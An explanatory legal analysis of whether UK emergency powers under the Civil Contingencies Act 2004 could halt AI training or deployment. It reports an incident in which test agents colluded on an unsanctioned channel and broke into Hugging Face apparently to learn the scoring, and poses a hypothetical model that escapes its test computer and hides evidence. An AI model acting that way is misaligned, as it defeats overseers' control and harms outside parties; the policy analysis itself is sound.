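# Using Part 2 of the UK Civil Contingencies Act 2004 to halt AI training or deployment

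## The Act, its emergency powers and what halting AI would mean

The *Civil Contingencies Act 2004* (the Act) is the United Kingdom's general law on emergencies. Part 1 requires councils, emergency services and other bodies to plan for disasters. Part 2 lets the King, acting on ministers' advice, make temporary laws in a serious emergency before Parliament has voted on them. A senior minister can use the same power when there is no time to go through the King. These temporary laws, called emergency regulations, can do almost anything an Act of Parliament can.

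Part 2 does not mention computers, software or artificial intelligence, but it is the most general law ministers could turn to if an AI system were causing serious harm in the UK or seemed about to. In 2026 Parliament argued over whether the country needs a separate power to shut down AI, which depends partly on what ministers can already do. The security concern behind that argument is now mainstream. In *Are we ready?* (November 2026), the House of Lords National Resilience Committee repeated a warning from the Director of MI5, the domestic security service, that AI is "supercharging" risks from cyber-attacks to the development of biological weapons.

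### Why Parliament passed the Act

In autumn 2000, protesters against fuel prices blockaded refineries and depots, and petrol stations ran dry. Severe floods came the same autumn and winter, and in 2001 foot and mouth, a highly contagious livestock disease, spread across the country. These events prompted the Deputy Prime Minister to announce a review of emergency planning, according to *Civil Contingencies Act 2004*, a short guide by the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, the Cabinet Office unit then responsible for such planning. The review's public consultation reinforced ministers' view that the existing law no longer worked.

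That law consisted of two Acts. The Civil Defence Act 1948 governed local planning, but only for defence against "a hostile attack by a foreign power", according to the official notes to the *Civil Contingencies Act 2004*, so planning for a flood fell outside its purpose. It covered only local authorities, police authorities and some fire authorities. The Emergency Powers Act 1920 governed emergency law-making. It defined an emergency as interference with listed services and resources that would deprive the community of the essentials of life. Governments used it twelve times, the last in 1974. By 2000 the list was out of date, and in the Secretariat's view the 1920 Act did not clearly cover terrorism or threats to the environment.

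The Act defines an emergency mainly by its consequences. An event or situation qualifies if it threatens serious damage to human welfare or the environment, whatever its cause. Only the third category, damage to the security of the UK, requires a particular cause, war or terrorism. This is why it is reasonable to ask whether a 2004 statute applies to AI.

Ministers consulted on a draft Bill in summer 2003, and a joint committee of both Houses examined it. The Act received Royal Assent on 18 November 2004. Part 2 came into force on 10 December 2004 and most of Part 1 in November 2005.

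### Planning in Part 1, emergency powers in Part 2

Part 1 of the Act covers preparation for emergencies. "Category 1 responders", which include councils, police forces, fire and ambulance services, parts of the NHS and the Environment Agency, must assess risks, keep plans, warn the public and share information with one another. "Category 2 responders", which include electricity and water companies, railways, airports and telephone networks, need only co-operate and share information. Neither list includes AI developers or data-centre operators as such. Section 5 lets ministers order only Category 1 bodies, and only to perform functions those bodies already have. Part 1 might help hospitals and police prepare for an AI incident, but it gives nobody the power to switch off a model.

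Part 2 lets the government make new law quickly. Under section 20 the King makes emergency regulations by Order in Council, the usual form for law made by the monarch on ministers' advice. A senior minister (the Prime Minister, a Secretary of State or the Commissioners of the Treasury) may make them instead if arranging an Order would cause serious delay. Whoever makes them must be satisfied that an emergency has occurred, is occurring or is about to occur, that new provision is necessary to prevent, control or mitigate some aspect or effect of it, and that the need is urgent. Each provision must also be appropriate and proportionate to the problem. Within those limits the regulations can do anything an Act could, with a few exceptions. For instance, they cannot ban strikes, compel military service or amend the Human Rights Act 1998. They are still subordinate legislation (law that ministers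 make under an Act), so a court can quash them. The minister must lay them before Parliament as soon as is reasonably practicable. They lapse seven days after that unless both Houses approve them, and after 30 days in any event, though ministers may then make new ones.

The geographical threshold also differs. Under Part 1, a threat to welfare or the environment in "a place" in the UK is enough. Under section 19, the threat must be to the UK as a whole, to England, Scotland, Wales or Northern Ireland, or to an English region. The Secretariat describes this as a higher threshold, meant for very serious emergencies that affect a larger area.

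Ministers had never used Part 2 as of July 2026, according to the Cabinet Office's public consultation on the Act, *Civil Contingencies Act 2004 Post-Implementation Review 2027* (2026). The public record up to early December 2026 shows no use since then, and a use would be hard to miss because regulations have to go before both Houses. The Cabinet Office's *Civil Contingencies Act Post-Implementation Review 2022* (2022) records that ministers considered the powers during the coronavirus pandemic but managed without them. Parliament has barely amended Part 2. The main change to it in the official text of the *Civil Contingencies Act 2004*, current to 20 July 2026, is the removal of a section on tribunals.

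So no court has reviewed Part 2 regulations, and no minister has had to defend any. A view on whether Part 2 would support an AI halt has to rest on the statute's wording, official guidance and how judges have treated comparable powers, which is a reason to be somewhat sceptical of confident claims either way.

That may change. The public inquiry into the pandemic recommended that the government review whether Part 2 could be used early in a serious emergency, until Parliament can pass more specific legislation. The 2026 consultation, which closed in early October, included a question on whether the conditions for using the powers are still appropriate. In 2022 the Cabinet Office had advised against changing them, and 77% of those who answered an earlier question on this agreed.

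### The triple lock

Ministers and officials call those conditions the "triple lock". The phrase is not in the Act, but the Government was using it before the Act passed. TheyWorkForYou's transcript *Clause 18* (2004) records an MP in a Commons committee that February referring to "what the Government call the triple lock". The MP, who wanted a higher threshold, placed the three locks in three clauses of the Bill, which covered the meaning of emergency, the conditions for making regulations and proportionality.

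Official guidance has kept the label ever since. The locks in the Cabinet Office's current guidance, worded almost identically in 2022, require that an emergency has occurred, is occurring or is about to occur; that the provisions are "necessary and urgent" for preventing, controlling or mitigating an aspect or effect of it; and that the regulations are "appropriate and proportionate". They are usually shortened to emergency, necessity and proportionality.

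Section 21 of the Act sets three conditions for making emergency regulations, which are emergency, necessity and urgency. The Cabinet Office treats urgency as part of necessity. Proportionality is a separate requirement. Under section 20(5), the person making the regulations must declare that their effect is "in due proportion" to the aspect or effect of the emergency they are aimed at, and section 23(1) applies the same test to each provision. Section 21 therefore determines whether ministers may make regulations, while proportionality limits what those regulations may contain. Regulations that halted one dangerous model and also closed every data centre in the country might meet the section 21 conditions but still be unlawful because they were disproportionate.

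Section 20(5) also requires whoever makes the regulations to declare them compatible with Convention rights, the rights in the European Convention on Human Rights that UK courts can enforce. This requirement is not part of the triple lock.

Under the Act, the person making the regulations must be "satisfied" that the conditions hold, although guidance tends to present these locks as plain facts, such as "an emergency has occurred". The Act's wording leaves ministers some room for judgement, but the courts can still review that judgement.

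The widest gap between guidance and statute concerns necessity. Under the Secretariat's guidance, existing powers must be insufficient and there must be no time to bring forward a Bill in the usual way. Under Ready Scotland's *Emergency powers*, a page on the Scottish Government's resilience website, ministers also cannot use emergency powers if existing powers are sufficient, however serious the emergency. Section 21 has no condition about a Bill, and under section 21(6) it is enough that existing law "might be insufficiently effective", or that ministers cannot find out whether it covers a measure without risking serious delay. Where the guidance and the Act differ, the Act prevails. The difference could be decisive for AI, because in the first hours of an incident government lawyers may well be unsure which existing statute, if any, applies to a company's model.

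### Training, deployment and three kinds of order

An AI model of the kind at issue here is a very large file of numbers called weights. Training sets these numbers. Computers feed the model huge quantities of text, images or other data, measure how far its output is from what the developers want, and adjust the weights slightly, over and over. For the largest models, this takes thousands of specialised chips weeks or months. In later stages the model attempts tasks, often by writing and running code, and the developers' software adjusts the weights according to how well it did. Developers save copies during training, and even these unfinished copies are models that someone can run.

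Deployment means running a model to do work for somebody. A company may offer it to the public through an app, sell access to businesses that build it into their products, or keep it for its own staff. Many models now run as agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, using software, websites and other computers as a person would.

Both activities usually take place in data centres, which are buildings full of computers with heavy-duty power and cooling. The company that develops a model often rents its computers from another company that runs the building, so ministers could target either one. The developer controls the model, while the data centre operator can cut off the electricity or network connection, probably without knowing much about what is running inside.

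"Halting AI" can therefore mean different things. A *training halt* is an order to stop building or further training a model. It delays the developer and leaves expensive chips idle, but it is fairly easy to reverse, since training can normally restart from the last saved copy. The saved copies would still exist, and an order covering only training would not stop the developer from running them.

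A *deployment halt* is an order to stop running a model or offering it to users. It can have much larger side effects than a training halt, because hospitals, banks or software firms that have built the model into their systems lose it at the same moment as the people misusing it. Anyone the order doesn't cover who has a copy of the weights can keep running the model on other machines, and that may be a great many people if the developer has published the weights.

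An *access block* is an order that stops people in the UK from reaching a model that runs abroad, for example by requiring internet providers to block the service or app stores to remove it. The model keeps running for users in the rest of the world, and determined users in the UK can often get around the block by disguising their location.

Training and deployment overlap more than these definitions suggest. A model in the late stages of training may be running code on real computers, and a company may keep training a model it already sells. The drafters of an order would have to decide whether testing a model counts as running it, and whether a small update counts as further training. A loose definition would leave the dangerous activity lawful or stop far more than ministers intended.

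### Three hypothetical cases

Three invented situations show how the statutory tests would work in practice.

- *The attack case (hypothetical).* AI agents running in a UK data centre are disabling hospital and electricity systems now. Ministers want to stop them within hours.
- *The training case (hypothetical).* A company is training a model in the UK that government scientists fear could escape its developers' control. No harm has happened yet, and the company intends to carry on.
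- *The foreign-model case (hypothetical).* People are using a model run from the United States to cause serious harm in the UK. The model itself does not run anywhere in the UK.

The attack case calls for a deployment halt and is the easiest fit for the Act, which was written around disrupted supplies and services. The training case calls for a training halt, but the argument for acting rests entirely on a forecast about which government scientists and the company disagree. In the foreign-model case, the damage is plainly happening in the UK, but the people and machines that could end it are abroad. Ministers could impose an access block or try to order the foreign company to stop.

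## Which AI incidents count as an emergency under the Act

Part 2 applies only in an emergency. Section 19 defines the term, and section 21(2) requires that the emergency "has occurred, is occurring or is about to occur". Whether an AI incident meets the definition depends mostly on the kind of harm and how wide an area it affects, and most large attacks on essential services would qualify. The timing condition is harder to meet, and it probably decides whether ministers could use Part 2 to stop a training run before anyone comes to harm.

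Section 19(1) covers three kinds of threat: serious damage to human welfare, serious damage to the environment, and war or terrorism that endangers the country's security.

### Events, situations and threats

The Act does not define "event", "situation" or "serious", so a court would start from their ordinary meaning. An event happens at a particular time, like an explosion or a cyber-attack. A situation is a state of affairs that can last for months and need not start with an incident. AI agents switching off a power station would be an event. A developer holding a poorly secured model that can break into other companies' computers would be a situation at most.

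An event or situation need only threaten the damage, not cause it. MPs argued about this in February 2004, when a Commons committee examined the clause that became section 19. Richard Allan, a Liberal Democrat, used the fuel blockades of 2000 as an example of an emergency that had done little damage in the end. Nigel Evans, a Conservative, replied that health service managers had gone on television to warn that staff could not get to hospital. Both were probably right about the facts, but the threat Evans described is what matters under section 19.

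"Serious" describes the damage, not its probability. In the same debate, transcribed by TheyWorkForYou, the Plaid Cymru MP Elfyn Llwyd noted that the draft Bill had covered a situation that "presents a serious threat", and that the Government had changed this to one that "threatens serious damage". Llwyd worried that a fairly innocuous event might now qualify. The change also makes it easier to bring AI within the Act. A 2% chance of a catastrophe is arguably not a serious threat, since the catastrophe will probably not happen, but it is easier to describe as a threat of serious damage. The Act sets no minimum probability, but "threatens" must still mean more than "could conceivably lead to", or almost anything would qualify.

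Allan wanted to replace "serious" with "severe", because Part 1 and Part 2 used the same word for different purposes. He called the first of the three locks, as drafted, "a dodgy Yale lock". Fiona Mactaggart, the Home Office minister, answered that the clause was about the type of event, and that the requirement of necessity dealt with degree. So ministers never intended the definition to be the main limit on their powers. Showing that an AI incident meets section 19 is only the first step in making a case for emergency regulations.

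### The list of harms to human welfare

"Damage to human welfare" has a restricted meaning in the Act. Under section 19(2), an event or situation threatens it "only if it involves, causes or may cause" at least one of the following:

- deaths
- illness or injury
- homelessness
- damage to property
- interruption of "a supply of money, food, water, energy or fuel"
- breakdown of "a system of communication"
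- disruption to transport
- disruption to health services

The *Civil Contingencies Act 2004 Explanatory Notes* (2004), the Government's official commentary, confirm that the list specifies the possible harms "exhaustively". An event must involve a listed harm to be an emergency under Part 2, but that alone is not enough. A flu outbreak in one school causes illness, which is on the list, but it is not an emergency because it does not threaten serious damage to human welfare across a region.

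None of the entries mentions computers, but many AI incidents can still qualify, depending on which services the computers were supporting. The table applies the list to six kinds of incident, each large enough to meet the area test discussed below.

| What happens | Closest entry in section 19 | Does it fit? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI agents shut down hospital computers | Health services, loss of life | Yes |
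| A chatbot helps someone to release a pathogen | Illness, loss of life | Yes |
| AI agents stop card payments and cash machines | Supply of money | Probably |
| An attack takes a big cloud-computing company offline | No direct entry | Only if a listed service fails as a result |
| AI-run scams empty thousands of bank accounts | Damage to property | Probably not |
| A foreign state steals a model's weights | No direct entry | No, unless the theft itself threatens a listed harm |

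Whether some AI incidents qualify depends on words in the Act that nobody has had to interpret. The Act does not define "property", so it is unclear whether deleting a company's data counts as damage to property. Fraud moves money from one person to another but does not damage property, at least in the ordinary sense. The Act lists "a supply of money" alongside food, water, energy and fuel, which suggests that the phrase covers people's ability to get cash and make payments, not the financial health of banks.

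The *Civil Contingencies Act 2004 Explanatory Notes* support this reading. Once an emergency exists, section 22 lets ministers make regulations to protect banks, Parliament and public functions, but according to the notes, disruption of those activities "does not necessarily constitute an emergency". Ministers who wanted to use Part 2 to stop an AI attack on the tax authority, for example, would need to show that it also threatened something on the list, perhaps by stopping benefit payments.

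### The environment, war and terrorism

Under the environmental part of the definition, an event or situation also counts only if it may contaminate land, water or air with biological, chemical or radioactive matter, or may disrupt or destroy plant or animal life. AI agents opening the valves at a chemical works could meet this test even if nobody was hurt, and so could someone using a model to design a crop disease.

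War or terrorism counts as an emergency if it threatens serious damage to the security of the whole UK. Unlike the other categories, this one has no list of harms and no regional test. War includes armed conflict. For terrorism, the Act uses the definition in the Terrorism Act 2000, which covers acts intended to influence a government or intimidate the public in order to advance a political, religious, racial or ideological cause. Those acts include serious interference with an electronic system, so a group that used AI agents to crash the electricity grid for a political cause would meet the definition.

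The same conduct by AI agents acting on their own initiative probably would not count as terrorism. The Terrorism Act 2000 requires a design and a purpose, and it is doubtful that a court would attribute either to software. An attack by a hostile state raises a similar difficulty, because lawyers disagree about when a cyber-attack amounts to armed conflict. Ministers could avoid both arguments by relying on the human welfare ground, where the attacker's identity and motive are irrelevant. This is an advantage in the first hours of an AI incident, when nobody knows who or what is responsible.

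### A region, and not just a place

A threat to a single "place" is enough for Part 1, but Part 2 needs a threat to at least an English region. Hansard's *HL Deb 15 September 2004 vol 664 cc1206-41* (2004) records peers asking about this difference. Lord Waddington, a former Home Secretary, asked why a part of the UK was not also a place. Lord Bassam of Brighton, for the Government, answered that Part 2 was for disruption "of such a scale that extraordinary legislative measures are required". He said that if Part 1 had used Part 2's wording, it would not have covered the crowd crush at Hillsborough football ground, the Potters Bar rail crash or the fire at King's Cross Underground station. Hillsborough killed 97 people, so in the Government's view a large number of deaths in one place was not enough for Part 2.

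The Act's wording is less clear than Bassam's answer. Ninety-seven deaths in Sheffield are, on an ordinary reading, serious damage to human welfare in Yorkshire. But if ministers argued this, "region" would mean little more than "place", and a court would ask why Parliament had used different words.

An AI system that gave fatal doses to patients in one hospital would fall under Part 1. But AI incidents may often meet Part 2's geographic test more easily than crashes and fires do, because many organisations use the same model. If a fault appeared at the same time in every hospital that had bought the system, the damage would be regional or national from the start.

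Section 31(2) of the *Civil Contingencies Act 2004* gives "region" the meaning it has in the *Regional Development Agencies Act 1998*, which divided England into nine regions: London, the East and West Midlands, Yorkshire and the Humber, the North West and North East, the South West and South East, and an Eastern region. The 1998 Act gave each region an agency to promote its economy. The Government later abolished the agencies, and Parliament repealed almost all that was left of the 1998 Act with effect from 1 July 2012, but the current text of the 2004 Act still refers to it.

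A threat to a single English region probably still qualifies, although one could argue that there are now no regions and that only a threat to a whole nation of the UK will do. Courts generally treat a definition borrowed from another statute as part of the borrowing statute, so it survives when Parliament repeals the original. Sections 23 and 24 also require emergency regulations to name the regions they cover and to provide for a coordinator in each, which would make little sense for England if it no longer had regions.

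The repeals are also some evidence. Section 30 of the Public Bodies Act 2011 dealt with the end of the agencies, and its accompanying schedule removed a definition of "region" from the Sustainable Communities Act 2007 but left the one in the 2004 Act in place. That may have been an oversight, but in its 2022 review the Cabinet Office still treated regions as a working part of the 2004 Act, while describing the regional coordinators as a legacy of arrangements that had ended in 2010.

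The safest assumption is that the nine regions still exist for the purposes of Part 2. Ministers could also avoid relying on the regions by identifying a threat to England as a whole, which a serious AI incident there would usually justify.

### Job losses, elections and other harms off the list

Section 19 does not mention mass unemployment or election manipulation, two of the most commonly discussed harms from AI. Someone could manipulate an election by, for instance, flooding social media with convincing fake recordings of candidates.

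The draft Bill of 2003 did cover harms of this kind, extending to threats to the "political, administrative and economic stability" of the country. The joint committee of MPs and peers that examined the draft objected. Statewatch, a group that monitors civil liberties, quotes the committee's warning in *Liberties and democracy at risk*: "In protecting government, emergency powers could potentially be used against the civil population". The Government published a revised Bill on 7 January 2004 that dropped the reference to stability, according to Statewatch's *UK Civil Contingencies Bill revised and just as dangerous as before*. In the Lords, Baroness Buscombe welcomed the removal for the Conservatives.

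That history makes it hard to bring economic or political harm in through one of the remaining entries. If it were enough that mass unemployment "may cause" homelessness, which is on the list, or that lost wages disrupt a supply of money, any recession would be an emergency. Parliament more or less rejected that result when it dropped economic stability. Fake recordings that flood an election are also hard to include, because they do not disrupt a system of communication, which is still working normally when it delivers them. If they set off riots that threatened lives across a region, the riots would qualify, and ministers could then make regulations about the recordings as a cause.

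An attack on election infrastructure is a closer case. If AI agents wiped the electoral registers of several regions in the week before polling day, they would disrupt a public function, but public functions are not on the Act's list.

The Secretary of State can change this list by order under section 19(4), so that disruption of a specified "supply, system, facility or service" counts as a threat to human welfare. The *Explanatory Notes* describe the power as a way to add something that has become so essential that its disruption would warrant emergency powers. Cloud computing would be an obvious candidate, and an order could probably add electoral registration. An order could not add unemployment or disinformation, because neither is the disruption of a supply, system, facility or service.

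Both Houses must approve a draft of the order first, so section 19(4) is of little use during a fast-moving incident. Ministers could use it to prepare for one, but they have not changed the list since Parliament passed it in 2004. In 2026 the Cabinet Office consulted on whether the definition in Part 1, which has an identical list, still matches people's understanding of an emergency. It did not ask the same question about section 19, although it invited views on the triple lock as a whole.

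Ministers also cannot make something an emergency under Part 2 just by declaring it one. Part 1 lets them, with Parliament's approval, treat a specified event as falling within its definition. The Bill originally included a similar power for Part 2, and Oliver Heald, a Conservative MP, complained in committee that the Secretary of State could call something an emergency "just because he wanted to". The final Act left that power out, so an AI incident has to meet the Part 2 definition.

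### When an emergency is "about to occur"

Section 21(2) has a narrow reading and a wide one, and they give different answers for AI that has not yet hurt anybody.

On the narrow reading, the emergency is the disaster, so ministers may act once it has begun or is imminent, which might mean hours or days away. On the wide reading, the emergency is the dangerous situation that could lead to the disaster. Section 19 defines an emergency as a situation that threatens damage, which it can do long before the damage occurs. If such a situation exists today, an emergency "is occurring" today, even though the deaths might be a year away, and ministers would not need to show that one is "about to occur".

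The wording favours the wide reading. Replacing "emergency" in section 21(2) with its definition gives the condition that a situation which threatens serious damage is occurring. Section 21(3) also fits this reading because it allows regulations for "preventing" an effect of the emergency, which is possible only before that effect happens. Allan's amendments in 2004 would have inserted "immediate" into the definition, but the word is not in the Act.

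There are two good arguments against the wide reading. First, it makes "about to occur" almost redundant, since a dangerous situation precedes almost every disaster, and courts try to give each phrase in a statute some purpose. Second, flu viruses, ageing dams and terrorist cells may all cause death at any time. If that were enough, the country would always be in an emergency, and only the other conditions would restrain ministers. The examples in the *Explanatory Notes* also suggest a narrower reading, since a terrorist attack, disruption of fuel supplies, chemical contamination and an epidemic all have a recognisable beginning.

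Both sides could cite the minister, Mactaggart. She told the committee that Allan's amendments were unnecessary because the immediacy of the threat "and its consequences" was "already implied in the Bill", and that it was very difficult to imagine how the tests could be met without an immediate threat. This is roughly the narrow reading. But she also accepted that ministers might have to act at once against consequences that were some way off, such as birth defects caused by a biological agent, which would not appear for nine months. A court may consult a minister's statements to Parliament if a statute is ambiguous and the statements are clear, but hers are not especially clear.

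Other members had offered similar examples. Heald mentioned BSE, the cattle disease that can kill people who eat infected meat, because the Government would need to stop sales immediately even if nobody fell ill for two years. Evans asked about an asteroid due to hit the Earth in five years.

These examples suggest a reading between the two, in which the danger must be present and real but the damage can come later. With BSE and the birth defects, people have already been exposed, and some will become ill unless somebody intervenes. "About to occur" then covers the short period before the danger itself begins, such as when police learn that a group will release a pathogen tomorrow. This reading gives every phrase a meaning of its own and avoids a permanent emergency. It also fits what Mactaggart said better than either extreme.

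The hardest question about AI is how to treat a danger that may not exist, and the MPs' debate in 2004 does not settle it. They mostly discussed delayed harms whose causes were understood, such as disease from infected meat and damage from an asteroid strike. Only two of their exchanges were about uncertainty. Patrick Mercer, a Conservative, asked whether a single 25 lb bomb in Birmingham would become an emergency if intelligence suggested that more were planned elsewhere. Evans asked whether intelligence of a threat to the UK after the attacks of 11 September 2001 would have been enough, and who would interpret it. Llwyd described the problem best, saying that where damage is only threatened, the judgement may be "a highly subjective decision based on assumptions of cause and effect".

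### The three cases

The *attack case* meets section 19 on any reading. AI agents are disabling hospital and electricity systems, which disrupts health services and an energy supply, and people may die. The emergency is occurring. Ministers would only have to check the area affected. If the agents had reached a single hospital and the streets around it, the incident might not amount to serious damage in a region, although ministers could argue that agents able to disable one hospital's systems threatened other hospitals.

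In the *training case*, the answer depends on the evidence. Suppose the government's scientists believe, on general grounds, that models of this size are dangerous, but the company disagrees and nobody has seen the model misbehave. This looks more like a policy dispute than an emergency. A minister could say that a "situation" exists that "may cause" loss of life, but that would only satisfy section 19(2). The minister would also have to show that the training threatens serious damage in the UK. Before the training led to any deaths, the model would have to acquire the dangerous abilities, use them to get out, avoid recapture and then cause harm on a regional scale.

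Now suppose the scientists have tested a saved copy of the model and watched it break out of a secured test computer, copy itself to another machine and hide the evidence. The company plans to continue training tomorrow with the same security. Two of the steps are no longer hypothetical. A particular system has demonstrated these abilities, and the next stage of training could make it more capable within days. As with BSE, the danger is present but its consequences are delayed, though there is more doubt here about whether any harm would follow. Ministers could reasonably argue that an emergency was occurring or about to occur. On the narrow reading, they would still lose unless they could also show that an escape was close and that damage would quickly follow.

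It would be much easier to argue that the incident counts as an emergency if the model had already escaped, even if it had not yet harmed anyone. But halting training would then do little good, because the escaped copy would be elsewhere. The Act is therefore hardest to use before an escape, when halting training would help most. This problem comes from using an emergency statute for prevention, and clever interpretation can reduce it but not remove it.

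The *foreign-model case* raises a different issue, which section 19(6) answers. The event or situation "may occur or be inside or outside the United Kingdom". It makes no difference to the definition that the model runs in an American data centre, provided that the damage it threatens is in the UK. Allan used the attacks of 11 September 2001 as an example of this, since they happened abroad and plainly implied a threat to places in Britain. (The Government responded to them with an ordinary Bill.)

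The harm must still be of a kind the Act covers. There is an emergency if people are using the model to attack British water companies, but probably not if they are using it to defraud pensioners, however many lose their savings. Whether ministers could then order the American company to do anything is a separate question about the reach of UK law.

### The Hugging Face break-in

There is one real incident to test this against. In July 2026, AI agents taking an OpenAI cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* in August. It found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been communicating on a message board that OpenAI had not sanctioned, and that about 700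 of them joined the attack. They seemed to attack mainly to learn how the test was scored.

In September, Dame Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to Kanishka Narayan, the Minister for AI, about the incident (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). She asked about regulation, specifically what the incident meant for the UK's AI safety framework, what reporting requirements applied, and whether voluntary commitments from AI companies were still sufficient. The letter does not mention the Civil Contingencies Act, or any injury or loss of service in the UK.

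The break-in was certainly an event, and under section 19(6) it would not have mattered that both companies are American. It probably did not count as an emergency, because of the kind of harm and where the harm was felt. Hugging Face is not a health service or an energy supply. A security breach at one company falls far short of serious damage to human welfare in a region of the UK, even if one calls Hugging Face a system of communication because people use it to exchange files, or argues that the agents damaged its property.

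For the break-in to count as an emergency under section 21(2), ministers would need to point to particular agents that were still running, or that somebody was about to run, and that threatened serious damage in Britain. A supporter of the wide reading would argue that the break-in revealed a dangerous situation, because hundreds of agents had cooperated to escape their test and attack an outside company, and the next target might have been a hospital. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot", as the *Los Angeles Times* reported in November when California sued the company over it. But a warning shot is evidence of what similar systems may do later. If such evidence were enough, every company testing agents of similar ability would be creating an emergency all the time.

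Fairly small changes to the facts would change the answer. If the agents had planted malicious code in a model that hospitals across England download from Hugging Face, the code would have threatened health services as soon as it was planted, even if no hospital had run it yet. There would also have been a threat if copies of the agents had escaped OpenAI's control and started probing the computers of British electricity companies.

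## Whether emergency powers are necessary when other law exists

Ministers can make emergency regulations only if they are satisfied that dealing with the emergency requires new legal provision, and that the need is urgent. So the case for using Part 2 against an AI system depends partly on what ministers could do under existing law. Parliament has not passed a statute for stopping a dangerous model, but ministers could use several other statutes to act against its electricity supply, its network connections or the companies behind it.

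Gaps in those laws and doubts about them strengthen the case for emergency regulations, so the necessity condition would probably not stop ministers from using them against an attack already under way. For a training run, the urgency condition is harder to meet than the necessity condition.

### The wording of section 21

Section 21(3) of the *Civil Contingencies Act 2004* requires that it be "necessary to make provision" to prevent, control or mitigate an aspect or effect of the emergency. Provision here means a legal rule, such as a ban, a duty or a power to give orders. Section 21(4) also requires the need for that provision to be urgent.

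On its own, "necessary" would be a strict requirement, because if ministers can already order a data centre to shut down, they do not, in the ordinary sense, need a new power to do so. Sections 21(5) and 21(6) relax this requirement where the new provision would overlap with existing law.

Section 21(5) covers regulations that would repeat a rule already in force. Breaking into a hospital's computers is already a crime, for example, so a regulation that banned companies from using AI agents to do it would mostly repeat the criminal law. Section 21(6) covers regulations that would do something ministers could do under another statute, such as giving directions to electricity companies. Either way, the overlapping provision still counts as necessary if at least one of these is true:

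- using the existing law would risk serious delay
- finding out whether ministers can use it would risk serious delay
- the existing law "might be insufficiently effective"

These tests are easy to meet. If a regulator could ask a court to block a service but would have to wait two weeks for a hearing, there would be a risk of serious delay. If government lawyers disagreed during an emergency about whether a telecoms statute covers the cables inside a data centre, ministers would not have to settle the question first, because the time needed to settle it is itself a ground for new provision. A power that clearly applies but might leave some copies of the model running "might be insufficiently effective".

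Both subsections introduce their lists with "in particular", so the lists are examples and other reasons could also make an overlapping provision necessary. But if an existing power clearly covers the situation, works in the time available and would solve the whole problem, it is hard to see how a duplicate would be necessary.

Ministers might also struggle to rely on legal doubts that they could have resolved beforehand. An official who first reads the relevant statutes during an attack may be unsure what they cover, but the Government has known about AI risks for years, and a judge might wonder why nobody had checked. Poor preparation would probably damage ministers' credibility more than their legal case, because section 21 does not exclude emergencies that they failed to plan for.

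### Whether ministers must try Parliament first

Official guidance treats Part 2 as unavailable when there is time to pass a Bill. The Cabinet Office's 2022 review similarly described Part 2's conditions as a way of ensuring that emergency legislation goes through Parliament normally wherever possible. If this were a legal requirement, it would matter a great deal for AI, because Parliament can pass an Act in a day.

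The Act does not make emergency powers depend on whether Parliament has time to pass a new Bill. Sections 21(5) and 21(6) refer only to an "enactment" or "existing legislation", which do not cover a Bill that has not been introduced. Parliament did include a condition about lack of time in section 20, but it concerns Orders in Council. A senior minister may make the regulations only if arranging an Order would cause serious delay, and the Act has no similar condition for Bills.

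The rules on parliamentary approval support the same reading. Regulations lapse within days unless both Houses approve them, and if Parliament is adjourned it has to be recalled. The Act is therefore written on the assumption that Parliament will often be able to meet very soon after ministers make regulations. If ministers could make regulations only when Parliament was unable to meet, they could hardly ever use Part 2.

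The best argument against using emergency powers rests on the ordinary meaning of "necessary". If Parliament could pass an Act before any harm occurred, ministers would not need to legislate by themselves. Courts also tend to read very broad ministerial powers narrowly, and few powers are broader than this one. But this argument is strongest when there is plenty of time, and then the need is probably not urgent anyway. If the choice were between making regulations tonight and passing an Act on Saturday, a court would probably leave the decision to ministers.

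Even if Parliament debates a Bill in a single day, officials also need time to draft it. Edward Argar, a health minister, said that officials spent about three and a half weeks of very intense work drafting the Coronavirus Bill. They could draw on draft legislation that the Government had prepared after a simulated flu outbreak in 2016. A Bill to stop an AI system would raise drafting problems that public health legislation does not, such as how to define training.

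### The choice of law for COVID-19

The pandemic is the closest thing to a test of these conditions. Ministers considered Part 2 in early 2020 but used two other statutes. The Coronavirus Act 2020, which was introduced as a bill on 19 March and became law on 25 March, covered matters such as health service staffing, sick pay and court hearings by video, but it gave ministers no power to lock down England. For that they used the Public Health (Control of Disease) Act 1984, which Parliament had strengthened in 2008 after the SARS outbreak. The first lockdown regulations took effect on 26 March, and the Commons did not debate them until 4 May.

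The Government gave several explanations for not using Part 2 against Covid-19. The Commons Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee collected most of them in *Parliamentary Scrutiny of the Government's handling of Covid-19* (2020). Michael Gove, then the Cabinet Office minister, told MPs that the powers were for "an unexpected bolt from the blue" and not for a developing threat. Jacob Rees-Mogg, the Leader of the House, said that ministers had known about the problem too early for it to qualify as an emergency. In written evidence, the Government argued that the measures were urgent but there was still time to pass ordinary legislation. Katharine Hammond, who ran the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, argued that, in the spirit of the Act, Part 2 is a last resort.

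Penny Mordaunt, the Paymaster General, told the committee that the decision not to use Part 2 was legal and not political. She later wrote that the Coronavirus Act offered "greater legal certainty". She explained that under Part 2, Parliament would have had to approve the regulations within seven days and could have amended them, courts could have struck them down, and ministers would have had to renew them every 30 days. The committee found it "troubling" that she cited Part 2's safeguards as a reason not to use it.

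Gove and Rees-Mogg's argument is weak. Section 21 does not require an emergency to be unforeseen, and it covers one that is "about to occur", which ministers can only know about if they have foreseen it. The legal experts who gave evidence to the Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee all thought that the Government had misread the Act. David Davis, a Conservative MP, told the Commons that Daniel Greenberg, the Speaker's Counsel, considered the powers "absolutely appropriate" for the pandemic. The argument about time for ordinary legislation is also weak. The committee pointed out that the Act never mentions potential legislation, and concluded that ministers had made a political choice.

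Ministers barely used a better legal argument, that the 1984 Act already let them impose a lockdown. Lord Sumption and Lady Hale, both former Supreme Court judges, and Tom Hickman, a barrister and law professor, told the House of Lords Constitution Committee that section 21(5) was a potential barrier to using Part 2. The committee agreed in its report, *COVID-19 and the use and scrutiny of emergency powers* (2021), that the section seemed to be a practical limitation, because there would always be some doubt about how quickly ministers could use other laws.

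That reasoning seems to get the effect of doubt backwards, because sections 21(5) and 21(6) make it easier to use Part 2 when ministers cannot quickly tell whether another law will work. Section 21(6) was also a more natural provision to apply than section 21(5), because the 1984 Act did not itself contain lockdown rules. It gave ministers a power to make regulations, and they could have imposed the same rules under Part 2.

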